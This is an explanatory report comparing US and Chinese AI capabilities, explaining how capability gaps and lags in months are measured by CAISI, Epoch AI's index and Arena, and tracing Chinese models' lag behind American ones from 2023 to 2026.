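# How the United States compares with allies, partners and rivals in AI, and how often it might lead or trail

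## What does it mean for a country to lead in AI?

Whether a country leads in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on how it compares with others in building AI systems, supplying the chips and data centres that run them, and putting them to use. The United States and China are far ahead of the rest, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of data from a research group that tracks the industry. Most comparisons start with the models, since anyone can test released models and compare their scores. But a country with the best model may lack the electricity to run it widely or be slow to bring it into factories, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about who leads.

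### Frontier models and what goes into them

A general-purpose AI model is software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of tasks, such as writing text or code or answering questions about an image. The most capable are called frontier models, but there is no agreement on how close to the top a model must be to count. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists competing definitions based on capability, risk or the amount of computing used in training. The safety commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes any model no more than a year behind the best.

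Comparisons between countries need a strict definition of the frontier as the highest level of capability that any publicly released model has reached at a given date. A Chinese model seven months behind the best American one counts as a frontier model under the one-year rule but not under this definition. A fixed threshold of training compute would be easier to check, but it has become a poorer measure of capability because developers now gain a good deal from later stages of training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* also sets no fixed threshold and treats the frontier as a boundary that moves with the technology. Companies also run unreleased models that outsiders know little about, so the public frontier may be some way below the real one.

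Building a frontier model takes computing power (compute), data, skilled people, and the money to pay for all three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the process in stages. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly by rewarding good answers, and this stage depends more on people than on chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the equipment costs even more. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips, the working unit of frontier compute in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of power.

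Countries hold very unequal shares of these inputs. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the American developer Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

A difference of that size has not left China years behind, partly because following costs less than leading. The price of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly, so a determined state can always build last year's model, as *Sovereign by necessity?* puts it. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps followers catch up even faster. It cannot by itself take a follower past the leader, because it needs a stronger model to learn from.

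### Gaps in points and lags in months

Two quantities describe how far one country is behind another in AI. The capability gap is the difference in score between the two countries' best models on the same date. The lag is the time between one country reaching a level of capability and the other reaching it, and calculating it requires a rule for converting scores into months.

Suppose that on 1 July country A's best model scores 150 on a test and country B's best scores 142, a gap of 8 points. If A's best model reached 142 on 1 January, B lags by six months. If neither country releases anything for the next three months, the gap stays at 8 points but the lag grows to nine months. If A instead releases a model that scores 158 on 2 July, the gap doubles to 16 points but the lag stays at six months. So a headline that China "closed the gap" can be true when measured in points but false when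 measured in months, or the reverse.

Real data also show that the same gap in score can correspond to different gaps in time. Epoch AI compared open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which users reach only through the maker's service. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models were behind by 8 points on average, and by four months. Yet about 8 points also separate two of OpenAI's closed models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which the company released more than eight months apart. The number of months that a point represents depends on how fast the leader was improving at the time.

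### Three meanings of "how often"

"How often the United States leads" can refer to any of three numbers. The share of time is the fraction of dates on which a country's best model is ahead on a stated measure. The share of fields is the fraction of a stated list of fields or indicators in which the country is ahead. The probability of leading is the chance that it will be ahead at a future date, according to a stated forecasting model or judgement.

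In a hypothetical example, country A has one rival, B. Over the past 1,000 days, A's best model outscored B's on 900, so A led 90% of the time. An analyst compares the two countries in ten fields, including models, chips, robots and electricity, and finds A ahead in four, or 40%. A forecaster gives A's best model a 70% chance of being ahead on a given day five years from now.

All three figures can be right. Models are only one of the ten fields, and A can lead in models almost continuously while trailing in six others. The forecast is lower than the share of time A has led because B has been catching up, which a count of past days doesn't show. The 70% is the probability that A will lead on the day in question, not the share of days it will lead that year. A will either lead that day or not, so checking the forecaster means collecting many of their 70% forecasts and seeing whether about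 seven in ten come true.

Each measure also has a limitation. A share of time doesn't reflect the size of the lead, so a day with a one-point lead counts as much as a day with a twenty-point lead. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 had been American. That gives the United States a 100% share of time, even though China's lag ranged from four to 14 months over the same period. A share of fields depends on how the analyst divides them. If A leads in four of ten fields, and the analyst splits one of the other six into three fields in which A also trails, A's score drops to four in twelve although its performance hasn't changed. The accuracy of the probability depends on the model or judgement used to estimate it.

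### Allies, partners, competitors and adversaries

An ally, such as Japan, has a defence treaty with the United States. A partner, such as the United Arab Emirates, works with it on particular matters without such a treaty. In May 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, defended selling advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, citing the need "to win the AI race", according to the Stanford page for Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. A competitor, mainly China in AI, seeks the same markets, talent and influence as the United States. An adversary, such as Russia, is a state that the US government regards as hostile to its security.

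More than one of the terms "ally," "partner" and "rival" can apply to the same country. Many American officials would call China an adversary as well as a competitor, and some of the people who most want to outdo China also want to work with it to prevent AI accidents. France is an ally, but the French company Mistral offers models that compete with American ones. The United Kingdom is even harder to classify because Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United Kingdom and the United States.

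Allies also make part of the American lead possible. The United States designs the leading chips but relies on others to make many of them. Imbrie, Kania and Laskai (2020) pointed out in *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* that almost all makers of chip-manufacturing equipment are American, Dutch or Japanese, and that firms based in Taiwan, the United States and South Korea fabricate nearly all high-end AI chips.

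### More than one contest

In economics, a country has a comparative advantage in whatever it gives up least to produce. Imbrie and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used the term more loosely, for the parts of AI in which a country is relatively strong. They held that no single formula shows who is "winning", and examined three building blocks (hardware, data and algorithms), the factors that enable development, such as a skilled workforce and funding, and the wider economic conditions behind them, including universities, immigration and research ties abroad.

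They saw a clear American strength in semiconductors and top researchers, but China was training AI workers at a pace the United States might not match. In data, they found that each side had advantages only in particular sectors. They also warned against relying on simple counts. China ranked first in the world in patent applications, for example, but state incentives can inflate such totals. They expected advances in algorithms to give neither country a durable advantage because the field was so open, but that judgement has dated, as the leading American developers have since kept their best models closed.

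Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND divided AI leadership by purpose in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025), describing five races between the United States and China.

| Race | American position | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|
| To innovate at the frontier | Narrow lead, thanks in part to limits on chip exports | Top models only months behind |
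| To bring AI into national security | Strong companies, but slow procurement and no early access to the newest models | State policy turns commercial technology into military capability quickly |
| To bring AI into the economy | Excels in software | Installs more industrial robots than any other country |
| To supply the world's AI technology | Focus on wealthy partner countries | Subsidised, "good enough" systems for developing countries |
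| To the bottom, on safety | Tempted to cut corners | Tempted to cut corners |

Nobody should want to win the race to the bottom, which leaves four races in which a country could lead. To address the race to the bottom, Kahl and Mitre propose narrow cooperation with China, such as sharing information on AI incidents. They call the American position outside the first race "far more precarious", which describes risk without saying that the country trails. The table therefore shouldn't be read as a score of one in four for the United States.

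Kahl argued in *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that an edge in one area of AI, such as having the best model, does not automatically carry over to others, such as military or industrial strength. Each country could plausibly end up leading in different areas. For many everyday uses, such as summarising documents or writing routine code, he judged the difference between the best American and Chinese models already marginal, so price and availability can decide which one people adopt. *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (Just Security, 2025) adds that there may never be a date on which somebody has won, because spreading AI through schools, armies and firms has no end point, unlike a moon landing.

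### "By a lot", or by a few months

In January 2026 President Donald Trump said three times in nine days that the United States was far ahead of China in AI, twice with the words "by a lot". Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, checked the claim for the fact-checking site PolitiFact and found estimates of a lead measured in months. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put Chinese models six months behind. Sacks, Trump's adviser, had said three to six months in June 2025. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace estimated that a Chinese company takes roughly six to 18 months to match the best new American model. Tuquero rated the statement Half True because the lead was real but small, and noted that China generated more electricity and offered more open models.

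Some of the low estimates came from people with a stake in the answer. Sacks gave his figure while arguing that overly strict export controls (limits on selling advanced chips to named countries) could backfire. Jensen Huang, who said that China was "nanoseconds" behind, runs Nvidia, which sells those chips. Still, Hassabis and Sheehan also estimated the gap in months, and the average gap in Epoch AI's index was seven months.

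Much of the disagreement over whether the United States leads "by a lot" arises because the phrase has no unit. The claim holds up well for compute. For models, it depends on how much a lead of a few months matters, which may be more than it sounds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, a country seven months behind would have agents that can complete tasks about half as complex.

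The answer also depends on when the comparison is made. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer American models, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In November Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, called the American lead in models undisputed and put it at six to nine months. He also said the United States had about seven times China's compute. The low end of Wang's range matches Hassabis's January figure, but neither man explained how he measured the lead, so we can't tell from the two figures whether it grew during the year.

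## How is the gap between two countries' best models measured?

Most published figures for the American lead over China come from one of three measures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, and Epoch AI use test results, while Arena, a public website, uses votes from its visitors. All three turn their results into scores with nearly the same equation. Their scores differ mainly because they put different evidence into it.

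### Item response theory

Raw marks can't rank students who sat different exams, since 60% on a hard exam may show more ability than 80% on an easy one. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, addresses this by estimating each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Applied to AI, it treats models as the students and tasks as the questions.

CAISI (2026) used the simplest version of the theory to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. It has one equation:

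p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's capability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where σ is sigma and e is about 2.718, turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73% if the model's capability is one unit above the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units above.

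Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so the analyst estimates them from a grid of successes and failures, with a row for each model and a column for each task. A computer searches for the values that fit the grid best. Tasks that only strong models solve are rated as hard, and models that solve hard tasks are rated as capable. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to link them.

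The equation is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 75% chance, for example, is odds of 3 to 1. Under the equation, a model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in capability. The stronger model's odds are therefore higher by the same factor on every task, easy or hard. Real models are less regular, as some are better at code and others at images.

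CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. Otherwise, a cybersecurity test with 285 challenges would count far more than a mathematics test with 30 questions. But this choice can still give individual benchmarks very different weights. If the nine benchmarks in the V4 Pro evaluation were the only ones counted, the single abstract reasoning test would carry 20% of the weight and each of the three mathematics tests less than 7%.

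### DeepSeek V4 Pro against GPT-5.5

CAISI published its results on 1 May 2026, a week after DeepSeek released V4 Pro. The table compares V4 Pro with two American models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, by the percentage of tasks each solved.

| Benchmark | Subject | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro's gap to GPT-5.5, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32 | 46 | 71 | 39 |
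| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44 | 60 | 78 | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | 79 | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 74 | 79 | 81 | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90 | 91 | 96 | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 74 | 72 | 79 | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 | 3 |
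| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 | 0 |

The combined scores were 800 ± 28 for V4 Pro and 1260 ± 28 for GPT-5.5, a gap of 460 points. By CAISI's rule of thumb, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds should be about 12 times V4 Pro's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, uses a slightly different conversion, where every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. That makes the factor about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves a task 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99% of the time. The same 460 points therefore amount to a gap of 43 percentage points on the first task and nine on the second.

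To estimate the lag in months, CAISI looked for an earlier American model at V4 Pro's level. It found that V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released on 7 August 2025, about eight months before V4 Pro. CAISI also fitted a trend line through each country's record-setting models, and the American line was roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

The margins of error on the scores have little effect on the estimated lag. If about 800 points is the right score for GPT-5, the American frontier rose by about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, an error of 28 points in V4 Pro's score would change the lag by only about two weeks, much less than the choice of tests can change it.

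### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index (the ECI) uses a model's overall score on each benchmark where CAISI uses its results on single tasks. It also adds a slope to the equation for each benchmark:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α (alpha) is the slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability grows. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on the steeper benchmark and about 35 on the shallower one. Steep benchmarks separate models of similar strength well but soon become useless, because every newer model scores close to 100%.

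Epoch AI uses an arbitrary scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. Its scores as of 1 September 2026 put V4 Pro at 149.2, almost level with GPT-5. So two organisations with different formulas and only partly overlapping tests matched V4 Pro to the same American model.

Which models count as "almost level" is still open to dispute, because countries advance in jumps. V4 Pro scored slightly below GPT-5, and the last record-setting American model it had clearly passed was o3-pro, from June 2025. The lag is ten and a half months if counted back to o3-pro and eight and a half if counted back to GPT-5. A lag for one company's model can also overstate its country's lag. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model, came out four days before V4 Pro and scored higher on this index, at 151.0. It had passed a model from October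 2025.

In late 2026 Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. The original method searched for the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted the scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The new method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each quantity and shows how likely each value is. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

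The computer draws thousands of complete sets of values, each reasonably consistent with the test results. The probability that model A is more capable than model B is the share of sets in which A's capability is higher. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the two models had shared the top score under the old method. The 72% describes how strongly the benchmark results favour Astra. It is not a forecast, and it doesn't mean that Astra wins on 72% of tasks.

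The margin of error matters when comparing countries, because a follower often "catches up" by a point or less. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, scored 157.3 on the September list, against 156.2 for the American GPT-5.3 Codex. Their margins of error overlap heavily. By a rough calculation that treats the two errors as independent and normally distributed, Kimi K3 has only about a two-in-three chance of being the stronger model.

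Scores on the index also change after publication. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166 points, but by November its score was 169. The new method explains only part of this increase, since it moved scores by about one point on average. New test results can also change scores. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a three-point difference represents about two and a half months of progress. It is therefore best to calculate a lag using two scores from the same edition of the index.

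*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) describes a more technical problem. The new method can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces it with 99.9%, and the choice of replacement affects the capability estimate. On the steeper benchmark above, an expected score of 99.9% requires a capability about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, compared with about 22 points for 99%. A model's other results reduce this effect, but perfect scores are most common among the strongest models, whose order matters most when comparing leaders.

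A single number also leaves out differences between fields, as Ho and colleagues acknowledged. Astra led the index on Lee's figures and set a record in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

### Votes instead of tests

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, under the name Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or calls a tie. The site then estimates a rating for every model from all the votes, using the equation

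probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. This is the item response equation again, with the opponent's rating in place of the task's difficulty. A model that is 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1. With a lead of 40 points, it should win about 56% of the votes that don't end in a tie.

Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary, yet journalists often turn such leads into percentages. If the best American model has a rating of 1,500 and the best Chinese model 1,460, the gap is 2.7%, the figure that Stanford University's AI Index reported for 2026. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating would change the gap to 8% without changing any predicted vote.

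If the leader's rating has been rising by 80 points a year, a 40-point gap equals six months of progress. The gap also depends on what visitors ask for. Many requests are for things both models do well, such as a short explanation or a polite email, so votes can be nearly even when one model is far better at long programming jobs.

The percentages mean little on their own because they depend on the scale used. V4 Pro was 37% behind GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale and 6% behind on Epoch AI's, yet both scales put it at about the level of GPT-5. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between American and Chinese models at 6% in June 2026, a record low, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). That is compatible with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released the same month, was comparable to an American model from six months earlier.

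### Two months behind, or eight

DeepSeek's technical report made V4 Pro look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, but on CAISI's tests it was eight months behind. Most of the difference came from the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro did worst on three that DeepSeek's report left out: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. A faulty set-up probably doesn't explain the gap, because CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond.

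Two of these were held-out benchmarks, whose questions are not public. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can also practise on similar ones, which would inflate V4 Pro's scores on public tests. But the largest gap was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so the use of held-out questions can't fully explain the gaps. CAISI did, however, estimate V4 Pro's score on that benchmark from a subset of the tasks. V4 Pro may also have been weaker at tasks that require long chains of correct steps, such as cybersecurity challenges and rewriting whole programs.

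*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 forum post, tested the effect of secrecy on a larger scale. Its writers, who run one of the benchmarks, compared open-weight models with closed ones on nine public and eight private tests. They marked thresholds on each test, usually every five percentage points, and measured how much later an open model first crossed each one than a closed model did. For example, DeepSeek's R1 crossed some thresholds in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had crossed in September 2024, a lag of 4.3 months. Across about 110 measurements, open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

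The post compared types of model, not countries, but counting only Chinese open models hardly changed its results from mid-2024 onwards. Its finding fits the V4 Pro case. Epoch AI also cites some evidence that makers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively. If they do, Epoch AI's own index would understate the gap.

The gap measured on private tests may be too high. OpenAI funded one of these tests, FrontierMath, and has access to most of its problems. ARC-AGI questions pass through the companies' own servers during testing. Both kinds of exposure could raise closed models' scores. Testers also often run open models through outside hosting firms, and faults in the hosting can lower those models' scores. All three reasoning tests were private, so the effect of secrecy is hard to separate from the effect of subject. The writers suspected that the gap on real work was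 even larger, but called this speculation.

### Easy tests and limited budgets

Tests also stop being useful as models improve. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. CAISI's three mathematics tests were already saturated. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on SMT 2025, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 95.7%, but Opus 4.8 did much better on both software tests.

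Small differences in scores near 100% also have a large effect on the odds. Going from 97% to 99% triples the odds of success, which is worth 200 points on CAISI's scale. SMT 2025 has 58 problems, so if it were the only test, a difference of about one problem could produce that jump. Harder tests in the suite reduce this effect, which is a good reason to keep adding them.

But changing the tests makes it harder to track a lag over time. CAISI's July report had no test of abstract reasoning, an area where V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 percentage points. The change of tests could therefore explain part of the apparent improvement from V4 Pro's eight-month lag to GLM-5.2's six-month lag.

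Results also depend on how much work the tester allows. When a model acts as an agent, running commands and reading the results, CAISI limits the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. It counts each output token in full and each new input token at 23%, then adds 2% of all input, including text the model rereads. An agent that writes 400,000 tokens, reads 500,000 new ones and takes in ten million in total uses 715,000 weighted tokens. That is within the limit of one million for PortBench but over the limit of 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. A tight limit lowers the score of a model that works well but uses many tokens, while a limit in dollars would favour cheaper models. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in budgets, instructions and the software around the model.

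Small details of a test's set-up can matter as much. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and the leading models' scores on those tests differed by less than that. In July, CAISI also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure everything the models could do. Ordinary customers get versions that refuse more requests, so the American lead in cybersecurity may be smaller for them than CAISI measured.

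### A government grading its rival

CAISI has a stake in the outcome because it belongs to the Department of Commerce and its mission includes advancing American leadership in AI. In CAISI's press release for its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, so outsiders can't check whether its tasks suit American models.

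CAISI replies that it committed to its overall set of benchmarks beforehand and did not select them based on results. This rules out the simplest kind of cheating, running many tests and publishing the ones where the rival did badly. It doesn't rule out choosing subjects in which American models were already known to be strong. The weighting also matters, because if the nine benchmarks stood alone, the three on which V4 Pro did worst would carry half the total weight.

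The best reason to trust the eight-month figure is that Epoch AI, which is not part of the government, also placed V4 Pro next to GPT-5. Epoch AI has ties to the industry, since Google DeepMind funded the paper behind Epoch's index and employed two of the five authors. But DeepSeek published V4 Pro's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the public tests. Britain's AI Security Institute has also joined CAISI in testing Kimi K3's cybersecurity skills, although that work was preliminary and covered few benchmarks.

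CAISI also publishes results unfavorable to American companies. It found V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and in July it judged GLM-5.2's cybersecurity capabilities similar to those of an American model only four months older.

### Levels that nobody has matched yet

The lag is still unknown for the leader's newest models because the follower hasn't matched them. Epoch AI's September 2026 scores show this problem for the four models that had set American records that year.

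| American record | ECI score | Release in 2026 | First Chinese model to match it | Lag on 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 5 February | Kimi K3, 16 July | 5.3 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 5 March | None yet | At least 5.9 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 23 April | None yet | At least 4.3 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 9 June | None yet | At least 2.8 months |

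The completed lags average 5.3 months, but China has already gone longer than that without matching GPT-5.4 Pro. Including the three unfinished lags at their current lengths is more misleading, because it lowers the average to 4.6 months even though all three are still growing.

Counting only the tests that the trailing country has already matched can understate the gap. Suppose country A passes a threshold on ten tests on 1 January, and country B matches it on five of them after four months and on the other five after twelve. The true average gap is eight months, but an analyst who checks in July sees only the first five matches and reports an average of four months. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they have methods that treat an unfinished period as a minimum instead of dropping it.

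*How far behind are open models?* dates each lag to the follower's release instead of the leader's, so every lag in the average is complete. The average therefore measures how old gaps were when new open models closed them. This can produce odd-looking entries. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 closed one gap that was ten months old, although the model itself was less than ten months behind the frontier. A sudden jump by the leader also has no effect on the measured lag until a follower matches it, which may take most of a year.

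## How often has the United States been ahead of China since 2023?

American models have held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023, but the lead in public voting has changed hands several times since early 2025. China's lag on the index was 14 months in the spring of 2024, more than eight months at the end of 2025, and between four and five months in July 2026.

### Three years of American records

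Epoch AI built its US–China series from the models that had the highest score in their own country on the day they came out. It dropped the first model on each side, Meta's LLaMA-65B and Baichuan's Baichuan1-7B, because the data begin in January 2023 and neither was likely to have been at the true frontier. For each day, it then measured how long it had been since the best American score was no higher than that day's best Chinese score. It counted scores within one point of each other as equal.

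The seven-month average is taken over days, not models, so long waits between Chinese advances count heavily. The longest wait was 14 months, from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 until a Chinese model first passed it in May 2024.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, beginning a second long wait for a Chinese model to pass it. Between July and December, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI released five strong models, but all five scored between 144.6 and 145.3, so the Chinese frontier barely moved. OpenAI's GPT-5 raised the American frontier to 150 in August and Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 154 in November, so the gap grew from under five points to almost nine. At the end of December, no Chinese model had passed o3, which was then eight and a half months old.

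That figure is sensitive to small revisions in the scores. In Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, DeepSeek V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, is within a point of o3. The one-point rule would have counted that as a match, ending the wait almost two months before Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 clearly passed o3 on 27 January 2026.

The finding that the United States was ahead 100% of the time rests on best estimates, and the two countries came close at least once. On 25 July 2025 Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scored 145.3, about two points below xAI's Grok 4, and the margins of error overlapped. A tie can't be ruled out for the 13 days until GPT-5 came out, but those days are only about 1% of the period.

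Epoch AI's count stops in December 2025, but its later scores can be used to extend it roughly. The four models that set records between February and June 2026 were all American, as were the two that held the record in the autumn. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169, and Bogaart and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on 9 November. The highest published score for a Chinese model is 157.3, for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

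This record omits Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger model that Moonshot launched on 23 October, because it has no published score on the index. If, contrary to the other evidence, it had been the world's best model from then until 5 December, China would have led for 43 of about 1,435 days, and the American share of the time would be 97%.

### A lead that changed hands

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, by contrast, found that American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that the best American model was ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. Both findings are based on votes by visitors to Arena.

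Both records can be accurate. A 2.7% lead in Arena's ratings means votes split almost evenly, so one good release can reverse the order, and another can restore it a few weeks later. Epoch AI's index includes harder tasks, which separate the leading models more clearly.

Stanford's finding rules out the claim that the United States has led on every measure since 2023. Calculating the share of time each country led would require the date of each change, because "several times" could mean a Chinese lead of a few days or of several months.

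### January 2025: DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached, using the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which keeps a common scale over time. At its release, R1 was 130 days behind o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

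R1's four-month lag was short compared with the lag for GPT-4, and R1 became the best-known example of Chinese progress. But it was much weaker as an agent. In tests by CAISI, it solved 25% of the software faults in SWE-Bench Verified and 17% of the cybersecurity tasks in Cybench, compared with 73% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA.

### November 2025: Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at that point. It solved 56% of the SWE-Bench tasks, more than double the share solved by R1, which was released less than ten months earlier. GPT-5, released in August, solved 63%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May, solved 67%.

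The difference was larger on Cybench, where K2 Thinking scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%. In mathematics, K2 Thinking scored 93% on SMT 2025 and GPT-5 scored 92%, a difference of less than one problem, but K2 Thinking trailed on OTIS-AIME 2025, with 84% to GPT-5's 92%.

CAISI found K2 Thinking only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1, from August. Epoch AI's scores also show little change at the top, with K2 Thinking level with Alibaba's best model from July, within the margin of error. But more companies were now near the Chinese frontier. CAISI regarded this as a sign of growing depth, since China's position no longer depended on one developer.

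### June 2026: GLM-5.2

By the spring of 2026 the best Chinese models were improving again. Epoch AI's May scores put Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, at 151.6. The American frontier had passed that level five months earlier, with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released the same week as Kimi K2.6, was eight months behind the American frontier.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 followed on 16 June. CAISI matched its overall capabilities to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released just over six months earlier, on 11 December 2025. In cybersecurity, its closest match was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February.

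Z.ai had described a smaller gap, placing GLM-5.2's coding between that of two more recent models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding and cybersecurity together. On CAISI's private PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with about 60% for Opus 4.6 and 61% for Opus 4.8. That was no better than V4 Pro had done in April, so the shorter overall lag doesn't reflect progress on every kind of task.

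### July 2026: Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, came closer to the American frontier than any Chinese model since R1. It was first on one ranking, Arena's front-end coding contest, in which visitors compare web pages built by two models. The technology blogger 老编聊科技 (2026), in *Kimi K3实测*, reported a rating of 1679 for K3, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 1631 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1618. By Arena's formula, a 48-point lead means K3 should win 57% of decisive votes against Fable 5.

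Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked K3 second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test in which models produce spreadsheets, presentations and similar work from thousands of input files. The tasks are fully private, so the result is an exception to the pattern of Chinese models doing worse on held-out benchmarks. But K3 cost more to run than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task.

K3 did much worse in cybersecurity. In joint tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI (UK AISI / CAISI 2026), K3 produced no full exploits on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most capable models averaged 20. In a simulated 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5.

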